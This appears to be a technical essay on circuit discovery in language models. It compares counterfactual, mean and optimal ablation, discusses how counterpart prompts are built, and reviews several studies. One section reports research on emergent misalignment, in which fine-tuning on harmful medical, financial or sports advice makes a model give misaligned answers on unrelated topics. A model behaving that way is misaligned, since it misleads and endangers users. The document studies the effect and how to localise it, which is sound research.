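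The same reasoning applies to IOI. According to Miller and colleagues, researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism by which the model decides to output a name, and mean ablation if they want to know how the model picks a name, given that it will output one. On this view, the choice of counterfactual determines which question the researcher is answering, so circuits found with different counterfactuals can differ without contradicting each other.

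The choice of output measure also affects which components the method finds. Mueller's example is Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. A previous circuit for this behaviour contained a feature (a pattern of activation with a recognisable meaning) that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit did not include the steps by which the model computes that feature. Mueller applied the same method but measured the strength of the feature instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. The previous circuit lacked these because a component can affect an intermediate step without measurably affecting the final answer.

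This reply answers much of the complaint about subjectivity, but it assumes that the map tests the question the researcher has in mind. Swapping the professions in Winobias seems to test who is giving the apples, yet the model often answers "nurse" either way. The reply also does not explain why circuits differ when only the sample changes and the question stays the same. In addition, researchers often name a circuit after the whole behaviour. Someone who uses the pronoun edit and reports "the coreference circuit" has answered a narrower question than the name implies.

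Sometimes a hypothesis can settle which map to use. Mueller and colleagues studied how models answer multiple-choice questions such as one about the colour of salmon, where the options are A gray, B black, C white and D pink. Suppose an activation carries information about the right option. It could hold the option's place in the list, which is fourth, or its letter, which is D. The table shows what the model should answer after receiving that activation from each counterpart:

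| Options in the counterpart | Its right answer | If the activation holds the place | If it holds the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gray, B black, C pink, D white | C | C | C |
| E gray, Z black, F white, L pink | L | D | L |
| E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | F | C | F |

Moving the right option while keeping the letters cannot separate the two hypotheses, because both predict C. Changing only the letters can separate them, but the place hypothesis then predicts no change, which is also what would happen if the activation had no effect. Changing both gives a different prediction for each hypothesis and for no effect. Mueller and colleagues used pairs like these to separate the two kinds of information in many layers. A researcher who already has rival explanations to test can therefore have good reason to prefer one map, but an exploratory search has no such predictions to guide the choice.

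### Fixed pairs in a shared benchmark

*MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, fixes the set of counterparts for each prompt, so all its users work with the same ones. It has eight types of counterpart for IOI, seven for arithmetic, nine for multiple choice about colours, and four for ARC, a set of school science questions.

Testing every method on the same counterparts makes small differences between methods easier to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The organisers tested them on prompts the teams had not seen, using the benchmark's counterparts. One measure was the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, with 0 as the best score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits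 scored 0.75, the better existing methods scored 0.03, and the best new ones scored 0.02. If each team had written its own pairs, a gap of 0.01 could easily have come from the prompts. Fixed pairs also prevent researchers from trying several ways of building counterparts and reporting the one that makes their method look best.

But a shared map has the same gaps for everyone who uses it. If both prompts in every pair contain the same information, no method tested on those pairs gets credit for finding the components that supply it. Methods may even rank higher on a leaderboard for matching the benchmark's map, since a search that uses the same kind of counterpart as the test has an advantage.

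The same counterpart can also work well for one model and badly for another. In the multiple-choice task, one type of counterpart replaces the letters A to D with random letters. Accuracy changes as follows:

| Model | Original prompts | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92% | 90% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 100% | 52% |

For Qwen, almost half of these counterparts would supply activations from runs where the model answered incorrectly. The same experiment on Llama and Qwen would use identical text but make different comparisons.

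The benchmark's colour questions have counterparts that change the object or its colour, but its science questions vary too much in wording for similar edits. In those, Mueller and colleagues therefore changed only the order and labels of the answer options. These pairs can show how a model selects an answer from a list, but they reveal little about how it recalls the scientific fact.

### When different circuits do the same work

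The low overlaps that Méloux and colleagues found would matter less if different circuits were interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) tested this with 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. Each model receives five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the same five tokens again, and has to produce the target.

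The experiments varied how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three independent searches for each condition in each model. The counterpart always replaced the repeated five tokens with random ones from the same band, so that the model had nothing to match.

The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. Only 15.4 per cent of the connections found in that model appeared in every condition. The connections alone might suggest that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

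Their behaviour gave little support to that idea. The experimenters started with the connections common to all conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on each band. In the largest model, accuracy on other bands rose 97 per cent as much as on the band where the search had found the connections. In the smallest model, the figure was 81 per cent, and even that small difference depended on the type of ablation. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

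A control experiment showed that the tests could detect a real difference. Small transformers learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the tests detected differences in both the structure and the behaviour of their circuits.

This weakens one argument against circuit studies, because a low overlap between two lists of connections doesn't prove that they represent different mechanisms. It has less bearing on Li and Janson's complaint, because the study changed the tokens but kept the map, so the question stayed the same. Circuits found with maps that remove different information may well not be interchangeable. In Winobias, for example, a circuit found by changing the pronoun could consist mostly of components that link gender with professions,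 and there is no reason to expect that circuit to identify who is giving the apples.

The study provides a test in which a researcher searches for one circuit with each map, then tests each circuit with the other map's counterparts. If both circuits pass, the difference in their connections probably reflects redundancy in the model or noise in the search. If a circuit works only with its own map, the two maps have probably isolated different parts of the behaviour.

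### Using and reporting several maps

Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to consider everything that could vary in a task and, where necessary, to use several sets of counterparts. For Winobias, this would mean running the pronoun edit and the profession swap separately and reporting the components found with each. A component found with both is a better candidate for a general role in resolving pronouns than one found with only one. Averaging the two sets of scores would hide this distinction.

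For each map, the report should state what information the edit removes, what information both prompts share, and how the full model answers the counterparts. Those answers would show that Llama-3-8B still favours the nurse after the professions swap places. Mueller also recommends testing a finding on separate data that differs from the original in controlled ways, which could include a map not used in the search.

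Méloux and colleagues also propose measuring stability. They tentatively suggest repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. Their own average was only 0.561. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits with low overlap can behave alike, so a low average is a better reason to test the circuits on each other's data than to discard them.

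Researchers should also publish the pairs themselves, since a verbal description can be ambiguous, as Li and Janson's "random distinct names" is for the IOI map. With the prompts, other researchers can see which version the study used, check the alignment under a different tokenizer, and run the same model with their own map.

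## Applying the method to general behaviours

Using several maps can broaden a study of names or pronouns, but the prompts are still short and written for one purpose. Li and Janson expect researchers to want to make much wider claims, such as that certain components are unimportant for mathematical calculation, play no part in keeping text grammatical, or don't help a model judge what other people think. They would also like to test components on text filtered from the training data instead of artificial prompts.

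In Greater-Than, one token holds the last two digits of the start year, one token gives the answer, and 01 is a reasonable neutral value. Tasks that use general abilities rarely have any of these properties. For example, a model does arithmetic both when it completes "12 × 13 =" and when it scales a recipe for four people to feed ten. The recipe may write its numbers as words, the calculation depends on amounts in every line, and the answer is a whole new recipe.

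Grammatical information is spread even more widely, because almost every word limits what can come next. A counterpart without it would have to be something like a scrambled list of words, which would also lose most of the meaning.

Reasoning about other minds can be hard to ablate because a neutral prompt may still require it. Suppose Mia puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Tom then moves them to a shelf. A model that tracks what Mia knows should predict that she will look in the drawer. Changing "leaves" to "watches" keeps the prompts aligned, but it makes the shelf the right answer. A story that doesn't reveal whether Mia saw Tom would be closer to neutral, but the model would still have to track what she knows. The components that do this would be active in both runs, so replacing their activations might change very little.

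### Li and Janson's argument step by step

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Interpretability needs to support claims about general behaviours.
2. Such claims require interventions on a wide range of prompts, preferably natural ones.
3. These prompts are much less likely to have token-parallel counterparts.
4. Researchers will therefore probably need an ablation that doesn't depend on token positions.

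The goal is reasonable, but Li and Janson's examples are all claims that a component is not involved in something. Counterfactual ablation is weakest at supporting such claims, because a small Δ doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. To show that a head has no role in calculation, a researcher would need input pairs that together vary everything a calculation depends on.

However, a wide range of prompts doesn't have to share one map. Elsewhere in the same paper, Li and Janson suggest that researchers may have to combine many circuit analyses into a "sum-of-the-parts" account of a model. Han and colleagues' pairs for 46 tasks are a start on this, but even a long list of tasks may leave out much of what people mean by arithmetic or social reasoning. Sampling natural text doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to choose a filter for what counts as arithmetic.

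The claim that natural text lacks counterparts is the least secure step in the argument. A prompt has to line up with its own counterpart, not with the other prompts in the dataset. For example, a newspaper could contain the phrase "The ministers who met on Tuesday", and changing "ministers" to "minister" gives an aligned counterpart that calls for "was" instead of "were". A researcher could make the same edit in thousands of sentences with different structures. Natural text becomes a serious obstacle when the relevant information is spread over many words, or when removing it changes the prompt's length.

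An ablation that ignores positions would avoid the alignment problem, but the researcher would still have to decide which prompts represent the ability. Li and Janson say only that a suitable pair "may be" difficult or impossible to find, and they don't test this with an experiment on mathematics, grammar or theory of mind.

### A neutral counterpart for one instruction

Instruction following is a good test of the method because people constantly rely on models to do it and programs can check some forms of it. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, contains instructions such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas. It is the only one of CircuitKIT's 16 built-in tasks that the library doesn't offer for circuit discovery. Seth and colleagues explain that compliance with instructions "has no natural contrastive pair".

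Take the prompt "Describe Paris using only capital letters." If each word is one token, there are several candidates for its counterpart:

| Counterpart | Same length? | Expected response | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe Paris. | no | ordinary text | no activations for the missing words |
| Describe Paris using only small letters. | yes | all lower case | gives the opposite instruction |
| Describe Paris using only short sentences. | yes | ordinary letters, short sentences | gives an unrelated instruction |
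| Describe Paris using only English letters. | yes | ordinary text | still contains a restriction to obey |

The last version comes closest to a neutral input, because almost any English description satisfies it. But the model won't divide its probability evenly between "PARIS" and "Paris". It will favour ordinary capitalisation, which is a specific competing answer. "Neutral" could mean that the prompt gives no reason to prefer either form, or that the model does whatever it would do without the instruction. These definitions lead to much the same behaviour with two unfamiliar names in an IOI sentence, but to very different behaviour with capital letters.

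A more serious problem is that all three counterparts of equal length contain an instruction. Any component that recognises a request and applies it to the response behaves the same way in both runs, so it does not show up in Δ. The experiment would mainly find components that deal with capital letters, although the researcher wanted to study how the model follows instructions. Deleting the instruction would expose the more general components, but the token positions in the two prompts would no longer align.

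Measuring the result is also harder than in IOI. A model obeys "use no commas" by leaving commas out, so no single token shows whether it has complied. The researcher could record the probability of a comma at every position, but the two runs may soon produce different texts. Giving both runs the same fixed response, as Im and colleagues did, keeps the positions matched. But if the instruction is to write in capitals, then once the response contains a line of capitals, the model can continue the pattern without attending to the instruction. The instruction's effect would then seem to fade even if it had determined the whole response.

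*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) uses much simpler instructions to obtain aligned pairs. In one dataset, a prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and the model must give the value of "glyph". In the counterpart, it must give the value of "fruit". The tasks in the other two datasets are to identify which of two people wanted to visit a place and to give the first or last letter of a word. Every answer is a single token, and only the keyword in the instruction changes within a pair.

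Pola and Balasubramanian replaced all the information at the keyword's position, one layer at a time, in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In early layers, the replacement often switched the answer to the counterpart's. After a certain layer it almost never did, and they take this layer to be where instruction following begins. When the task needed two steps, such as finding a value and then giving its first letter, this drop came at about the same depth.

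The drop shows that later layers no longer depend much on the keyword's position. It could mark where the model has finished copying the keyword to other positions, which may not be where it starts to carry out the instruction. The control experiment doesn't help to decide between these readings. It replaced tokens from the content part of the prompt and never changed an answer, but the content comes before the keyword, so its activations are identical in both runs and replacing them could not have changed anything.

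Researchers can also avoid having to align tokens between prompts by patching only the final token, which exists in prompts of any length. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It (2026)* uses scenarios in which a constraint is explicit, active or removed. The experiment copies the final token's activation from the explicit version into each of the others. The patch counts as specific only if it shifts the decision by more than one nat (a unit of log probability) when the constraint is active, and by no more than that when it is removed. The experiment therefore uses the prompt without the constraint to check for side effects rather than to supply the replacement activation.

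*Test, then Route (2026)* patches the same position to study conditional rules given in a prompt, and adds a check for damaged outputs, counting a changed answer only if the two permitted answers together still have at least 30 per cent of the probability. Both designs work with prompts that don't match word for word, but they detect only information that has reached the last token.

### Splitting a reasoning trace into decisions

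Long answers are easier to handle if researchers can find the few tokens at which the text could continue differently. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, did this for written deductions. Their models receive worked examples, a list of facts and a list of rules, then write a chain of inferences in symbolic notation. For example, if A is a known fact and Rule 4 derives D from A, the model can select A, apply Rule 4 and add D to the known facts.

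Nguyen and colleagues first measured the probability that four models gave to each token of a correct chain. The models were confident about most tokens, many of which were only syntax. Most of the uncertainty fell on three decisions: which premise to select, whether to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply. For each decision, a program then changed the prompt without changing its format or length:

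| Part changed | Decision affected | How the program changes it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | which premise | replaces a fact used in the chain and updates the list of known facts |
| Conditions of two rules | whether to stop | disables a rule with one premise and makes a rule with two premises applicable |
| Contents of two rules | which rule | moves the content of the rule in use to another rule number |
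| The selected premise | which rule | replaces it with a known fact that fits a different rule |
| The worked examples | which premise | has them search through the facts in a different order |

Each change makes a different token correct at the decision, so these are answer-flipping counterparts. The experiments supply the correct chain for each prompt instead of letting the model write its own. Because both chains have the same length, the decision falls at the same position in both prompts.

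To score an attention head, Nguyen and colleagues copied its clean activation into the corrupted run and measured how much of the difference between the two runs this recovered, using a ratio like CircuitKIT's F. Their metric was the logit of the original prompt's choice minus the logit of the counterpart's choice. They dropped pairs on which this metric differed by less than 0.5 between the runs, because a denominator near zero would make the scores unstable.

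In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 30 best heads for each decision make up about 3 per cent of all heads. Across the models tested, patching the same share of heads at the decision restored nearly all of the difference for choosing a premise or rule, and about 60 to 85 per cent for deciding whether to stop. The heads were selected on one dataset and tested on another, and results were similar in three prompt formats. Heads that read facts and rules earlier in the prompt had weaker and more variable effects, perhaps because several heads carry the same information. The search order in the worked examples also had a weaker and less consistent effect.

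This does go beyond single-answer prompts, but the facts are single letters and the rules follow a fixed notation. Supplying the correct chain also hides the models' own errors. When the models wrote their own chains, Qwen3-8B got only about 65 per cent of the steps right and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only about 50 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues set the selected heads to zero, rather than building pairs, for two existing benchmarks written in more natural language. With ordinary written reasoning, accuracy fell close to chance on ProofWriter and almost to zero on ProntoQA, while removing random heads did much less damage. The heads therefore seem to matter beyond the artificial data, but this evidence comes from zero ablation, which they acknowledge can cause damage by creating abnormal activations. Accuracy also fell, though less severely, on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the heads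 are not used only for deduction.

### Changing the model and keeping the text

Researchers can also get exact alignment by running two related models on the same text. If a base model and its tuned version share an architecture and tokenizer, every position matches, however long the text is. The researcher can then replace A(x) in one model with the same component's value in the other. Unlike a paired prompt, this replacement tests what training changed and where.

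In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 prompts, each with a response that people preferred and one they rejected. He measured the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. He then replaced the base model's activations with the tuned model's, one layer at a time. The difference increased most when he replaced activations in the middle layers.

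Layer 8 of the 16 layers, numbered from 0, also stood out in a regression, and Chaudhury takes this as further evidence that the effect is localised. But the coefficient is negative (−0.18), meaning that examples on which the two models differed more at that layer tended to show a smaller gain. This does not fit well with the idea that the difference produces the improvement. The study also covers only one pair of models, and instruction tuning changes much more than a model's preference between two responses.

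Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, chose this approach for IFEval because changing an instruction may change the task as well. They ran base and instruction-tuned models on identical prompts. Prompts without the instruction appear only in a preparatory step, which defines a direction in the tuned model's activations:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z(x_i)-z(x_i')\big]$$

Here $x_i$ contains the instruction, $x_i'$ is the same prompt without it, and $z$ is the activation at one chosen position. The rest of the two prompts need not line up, because only this position is compared. Sun and colleagues then measured how far each component from the tuned model moved the base model's activation towards $v$.

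The directions were reliable for only six IFEval tasks, including capital letters, titles and avoiding commas, and were too weak to support the analysis for the others. The choice of tasks therefore favours instructions that produce a clear signal at one position.

On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers. Ablating a few of them badly damaged compliance, but restoring them in the base model brought back little of it. When Sun and colleagues transplanted weights instead of activations, they found neurons in earlier layers that restored much more. They infer that the heads pass on a signal that the earlier neurons help create.

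The results also varied by instruction. Restoring the neurons found for one task usually helped most on that task and somewhat on others. The overall roles were similar across tasks, but some of the components that performed them differed, so a circuit found for the capital-letters task would poorly represent instruction following as a whole.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) applies model-to-model patching to freely written responses. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Haseeb and Tahir trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on dangerous medical advice, one on reckless financial tips and one on suggestions for extreme sports.

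For each of 50 prompts, they had an aligned and a misaligned response. They averaged the activations over each response and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Averaging allowed the two responses to differ in length and wording. Like Sun and colleagues, they used these pairs only to define what to measure. For the patching, they used identical prompts in the original and fine-tuned models.

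Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads by how far each fine-tuned head moved the original model towards this direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions. They then let the fine-tuned models write responses while replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those of the original model. At each step, both models processed the text written so far, so the positions always matched. The shares of responses that another language model judged misaligned but coherent were:

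| Condition | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced, average of ten sets | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

This is better evidence about an open-ended behaviour than a change in one next-token probability. But the test was small, with 16 responses to each of nine prompts. The medical result is fairly uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points for the difference between selected and random heads. The direction may also reflect differences in content or style, and all the response pairs came from the medical version.

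A base model is a natural counterpart only for behaviours that later training introduced. It can already write grammatical sentences and do some arithmetic, so comparing it with a fine-tuned version would miss most of both abilities. The original and fine-tuned models may also differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth version on harmless medical advice as a control. Replacement activations from that model would probably separate harmfulness from medical training more cleanly than those from the original.

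### Automatic counterparts

Model-to-model patching requires a suitable second model, so most studies will still need paired prompts. CircuitKIT can generate counterparts when a dataset contains only ordinary examples. Three of its strategies aim to change the answer:

| Strategy | What the software does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | finds a name or place and substitutes another of the same type | "the capital of France" becomes "the capital of Spain" |
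| Token swap | substitutes a single-token word with the same part of speech | "a wonderful film" becomes "a terrible film" |
| Role swap | reverses who acts and who is acted on | "the dog chased the cat" becomes "the cat chased the dog" |

The rules don't guarantee a useful counterpart. Replacing "wonderful" with "long" also preserves the part of speech, but might leave the judgement of the film unclear. Users can add validators that check the token count, whether the label is consistent with the edit, and how much the meaning has changed, as measured by a numerical representation of the text. The software can also report how much the edits change the model's behaviour on average.

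Entity and role swaps need recognisable names or sentence structures. Seth and colleagues warn that the strategies may have nothing to change in safety prompts or prompts for instruction-tuned models. In those cases, they recommend that users write the counterparts themselves. Many of the general behaviours that Li and Janson have in mind are cases of this kind.

Existing datasets can also supply pairs. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took theirs from CounterFact, a collection of facts each divided into a subject, a relation and an object. To find a counterpart for "Paris is the capital of", a program only has to look for another sentence with the same relation, such as "Rome is the capital of". They balanced the examples so that patching changed the model's answer in half of them.

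Researchers also trained a language model to predict the result of a patch. Qwen3-8B described the results of patches to itself exactly right 64 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent before training. This could reduce the number of experiments, but the predictions miss whatever the original pairs leave out. The method also requires people to divide each fact into its parts beforehand.

Language models can write edits for less regular text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs (2026)*, a model labels a text, makes the smallest edit it can that should change the label, and then labels the new version. One variant first asks the model to identify what its original label depended on. The last step checks whether the edit changes the model's answer. The study doesn't patch activations, but patching needs the same check.

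Asking for the opposite label produces counterparts that flip the model's answer. A program could instead request a neutral text and accept only edits that make the model about equally likely to give either label. But passing this test doesn't prove that an edit has removed the relevant information. A film review with equal amounts of praise and complaint might also pass, even though it is full of information about the reviewer's opinion.

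The instructions given to the model that writes the pairs matter just as much. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent? (2026)*, which is also not a patching study, used GPT-4 to write 300 pairs of requests to a mobile-network simulator. Its instructions were to change one or more settings, such as the scheduling policy, and leave the rest alone. If a patching study used a pair in which two settings changed, its results would not show which change a component responded to.

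Automation therefore takes over some decisions and moves others to an earlier stage:

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which words to replace | a parser, a fixed rule or a language model |
| Whether the lengths match | the tokenizer |
| Whether the model's answer changes | a run of the model under study |
| Which property the edit should change | the person who chooses the strategy or writes the instructions |
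| What counts as neutral | the person who sets the target label or acceptance test |
| Which prompts represent the behaviour | the people who designed or filtered the dataset |

The first three decisions take the most work when a study needs thousands of pairs. The last three require most of the judgement that Li and Janson call subjective. Automating that judgement means writing it down in a rule or a prompt, which makes it easier to repeat and inspect, but any mistake is then applied to the whole dataset.

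### Is the obstacle one of principle or of labour?

Much of the difficulty may well be the labour of building input pairs. Nguyen and colleagues turned a long deduction into a series of choices for which a program could write aligned pairs. A language model could help researchers do the same for many kinds of calculation or social reasoning. This is compatible with Li and Janson's idea of combining many analyses, and failures on one kind of prompt would show where the collection needs more examples.

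The argument that the method is limited in principle is that comparing a pair of prompts reveals only the components that respond to the difference between them. A general behaviour, such as treating a sentence as a request or tracking what a person knows, is often common to all the prompts. Swapping one request for another still leaves a request in every prompt. To remove the behaviour, the researcher has to specify a prompt that doesn't elicit it, and that prompt may differ from the original in many other ways.

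How hard it is to build a neutral counterpart depends on the behaviour. For instruction following, it is easy to imagine a prompt without the instruction, and researchers can partly work around the difference in length by patching the last token or a shared response. CircuitKIT leaves instruction following out, but studying it with paired prompts is not necessarily impossible, only difficult. Grammar is much harder because a text without grammatical information is hardly a text. More work won't produce a good neutral counterpart for grammar as a whole, but researchers can still study agreement, word order and tense separately.

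Studying narrower behaviours separately may also better reflect how the model works. Sun and colleagues found that different instructions rely on partly different components. If the same is true of arithmetic or social reasoning, there may be no single circuit for the whole ability, and a collection of narrower circuits would describe it more accurately.

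## Comparing with ablations that need no paired prompt

Some behaviours, such as grammar as a whole, have no good neutral counterpart, and others have one only if the researcher gives up matching tokens. Zero, mean and resample ablation need no counterpart, but the values they insert can distort the rest of the network's computation as badly as a poor counterpart can. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which also needs no counterpart and inserts the constant that reduces performance on the subtask the least.

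### Finding the constant

For a component A, the constant is

$$a^*=\arg\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a),\,\mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

and $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is the ablation loss gap with $a^*$ in place of A(x). Every prompt receives the same value, so it carries no information about which prompt the model is processing.

No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson search for it, starting from the component's mean activation over the subtask. They run the model on a batch of prompts with the current constant, measure how far its predictions are from the full model's, and adjust the constant by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. To test a finished circuit, they train the constants for 10,000 batches. For an attention head, they train the constant within the head's output space, so that it can't add anything to the network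 that the head couldn't.

An invented classifier shows how the methods differ. It gives the first of two labels a probability of $1/(1+e^{-a})$, where a is the output of component A. This output is 5 on input x and −5 on input x′, and 90 per cent of inputs are x.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Probability of the first label | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Mean | 4 | 98.2% | 0.40 |
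| Resample | 5 or −5 | 99.3% or 0.7% | 0.89 |
| Optimal | 2.14 | 89.5% | 0.30 |

Without A, the classifier can't tell the inputs apart, so the best it can do is assign each label a probability equal to its frequency. The optimal constant produces this prediction, but the mean makes the classifier overconfident because the classifier's output isn't a linear function of a. If the output were linear in a and the loss were squared error, the mean would be the optimal constant.

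### Why the gap is the smallest possible

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller gap than optimal ablation. Let g(a) be the average loss over the subtask when every prompt receives the constant a, and let V be the (possibly random) value that some other total ablation inserts.

1. By definition, g(a*) is no larger than g(a) for any a.
2. V is independent of the prompt, so the prompts that receive a particular value v are a fair sample of the subtask, and their expected loss is g(v).
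3. The gap of the other ablation is therefore the average of g(V).
4. None of the values in this average is below g(a*), so the average can't be either.

Inserting 5 everywhere worsens the classifier's performance by 0.49, and inserting −5 everywhere worsens it by 4.44. Resample ablation inserts 5 nine times in ten and −5 the rest of the time, so it worsens performance by 0.89 on average.

Both methods remove all the information A provides about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference, here 0.59, to spoofing. They accept that some spoofing may remain in $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ too, because every possible value of a component might convey some information to the network. Gradient descent also finds only an approximately optimal constant, so the measured gap can be somewhat above the true minimum.

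### What the counterpart can leak

The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because step 2 fails. The inserted value A(π(x)) depends on x, so the prompts that receive a given value are not a representative sample. For example, if the value comes from a sentence about 1701, the original sentence must also be about the eighteenth century.

A partial ablation can have a smaller gap than any total ablation. In the extreme case where π(x) = x, the replacement changes nothing, so Δ is zero for every component, however important. Maps used in practice change some information but leave some in place. For example, the IOI counterpart in Li and Janson still shows where the repeated name occurs, which is much of the information GPT-2 small needs for the task.

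A low gap under counterfactual ablation can therefore mean that the inserted value did little harm, or that it supplied part of the answer. The second case is a problem when the inserted value retains information that is part of the behaviour under study.

If counterfactual ablation has a larger gap than optimal ablation, spoofing must account for at least the difference, because optimal ablation removes at least as much information. If its gap is smaller, the cause may be leakage or a poorly trained constant. In Li and Janson's comparison with random circuits, the optimized Greater-Than circuit had a gap of 0.021 under counterfactual ablation and 0.029 under optimal ablation. But they had trained the constants for only 200 batches, and in their main experiments optimal ablation had the smallest gap on this task.

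### Single components on IOI

Li and Janson measured the gap for every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The rank correlation in the table measures how similarly two methods rank these components, where 1 means the same order.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Median ratio of optimal gap to this gap | Mean Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
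| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% | 0.0412 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |

Among the methods that insert the same kind of value into every prompt, optimal ablation gives the ranking of components closest to that of counterfactual ablation. The two methods try to avoid spoofing in quite different ways, so their agreement supports using optimal ablation where no counterpart exists. However, the correlation is with one particular mapping from prompts to neutral counterparts, so it also reflects whatever that mapping leaves out.

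In the last two columns, the optimal gap is 88.9 per cent of the counterfactual gap for the median component, while the mean optimal gap is only 12 per cent of the mean counterfactual gap. Li and Janson don't explain this difference, but a few components with very large gaps could produce it. Suppose nine components each have a counterfactual gap of 0.001 and an optimal gap of 0.0009, and a tenth has a counterfactual gap of 0.3 and an optimal gap of 0.03. The median ratio is then 90 per cent, while the mean optimal gap (0.0038) is 12 per cent of the mean counterfactual gap (0.0309).

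Something similar must have happened in the published results. At least half the components have a ratio of 88.9 per cent or more. Even if they accounted for the entire optimal gap, they could contribute at most about 13 per cent of the total counterfactual gap. The rest comes from components on which optimal ablation did noticeably less damage than counterfactual ablation. The methods therefore nearly agree on the typical component, whose effect is small, and disagree most about the size of the large effects. This isn't visible in the ranking, because a component can stay in first place while its gap shrinks by a factor of ten.

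### Results for whole circuits

Ablating everything outside a circuit gives spoofing many more places to occur. Li and Janson searched for circuits with each type of ablation, using a method they call uniform gradient sampling. It gives every connection a probability of belonging to the circuit and mixes the original activation with the replacement:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{A}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,a$$

For some connections, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and the gradient with respect to α indicates whether the connection is worth keeping. The search can adjust the constants at the same time. Methods that test or score connections one at a time can't easily do this, because the best constants depend on what else has been ablated, and retraining them for every candidate circuit would take too long.

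On IOI, with 1,000 of the 32,491 connections kept, the gap for the best circuit under optimal ablation was 32 per cent smaller than for the best circuit under counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent smaller than under mean ablation and 88 per cent smaller than under resample ablation. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits. By the reasoning above, spoofing probably accounts for a good part of the counterfactual gap, even with aligned prompts.

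They also tested the circuits that earlier researchers found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap 29 per cent lower than the hand-found circuit's on IOI and 42 per cent lower on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, optimized circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found ones had gaps 84 to 85 per cent lower on IOI and 70 to 84 per cent lower on Greater-Than.

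Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method. They reason that the hand-found circuits came from detailed study of the model, so a good test should score them as nearly optimal. This assumes the circuits are nearly complete. The differences may also be smaller because the constants are retrained for each circuit. The retrained constants might partly make up for a missing component, which would make good and mediocre circuits look more alike.

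If the constants could do this without limit, even a random circuit would score well. To check, Li and Janson compared optimized circuits with random ones of similar size:

| Task | Ablation outside the circuit | Δ, optimized circuit | Δ, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | mean | 0.264 | 4.529 |
| IOI | optimal | 0.176 | 2.723 |
| Greater-Than | mean | 0.033 | 1.010 |
| Greater-Than | optimal | 0.029 | 0.900 |

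Optimal ablation also improves the random circuits, but they still perform far worse than the optimized ones. Training was short, although in a smaller test, longer training did not improve the random circuits much. The constants therefore can't make an arbitrary set of components perform the task. This comparison doesn't show whether they can compensate for the loss of one or two components from a good circuit.

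### One constant for every position

In the circuit experiments, each component has a single constant that replaces its output at every token position except the padding token at the start, which is the same in every prompt and so carries no information about x.

An optimal constant can replace a component's output at any position, because the output has the same number of dimensions everywhere and the constant doesn't represent a particular word. It only has to be a value that doesn't disrupt later components, whereas a counterfactual activation has to go where a similar word stands. The constant can therefore replace activations in both "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" without anyone having to match their words.

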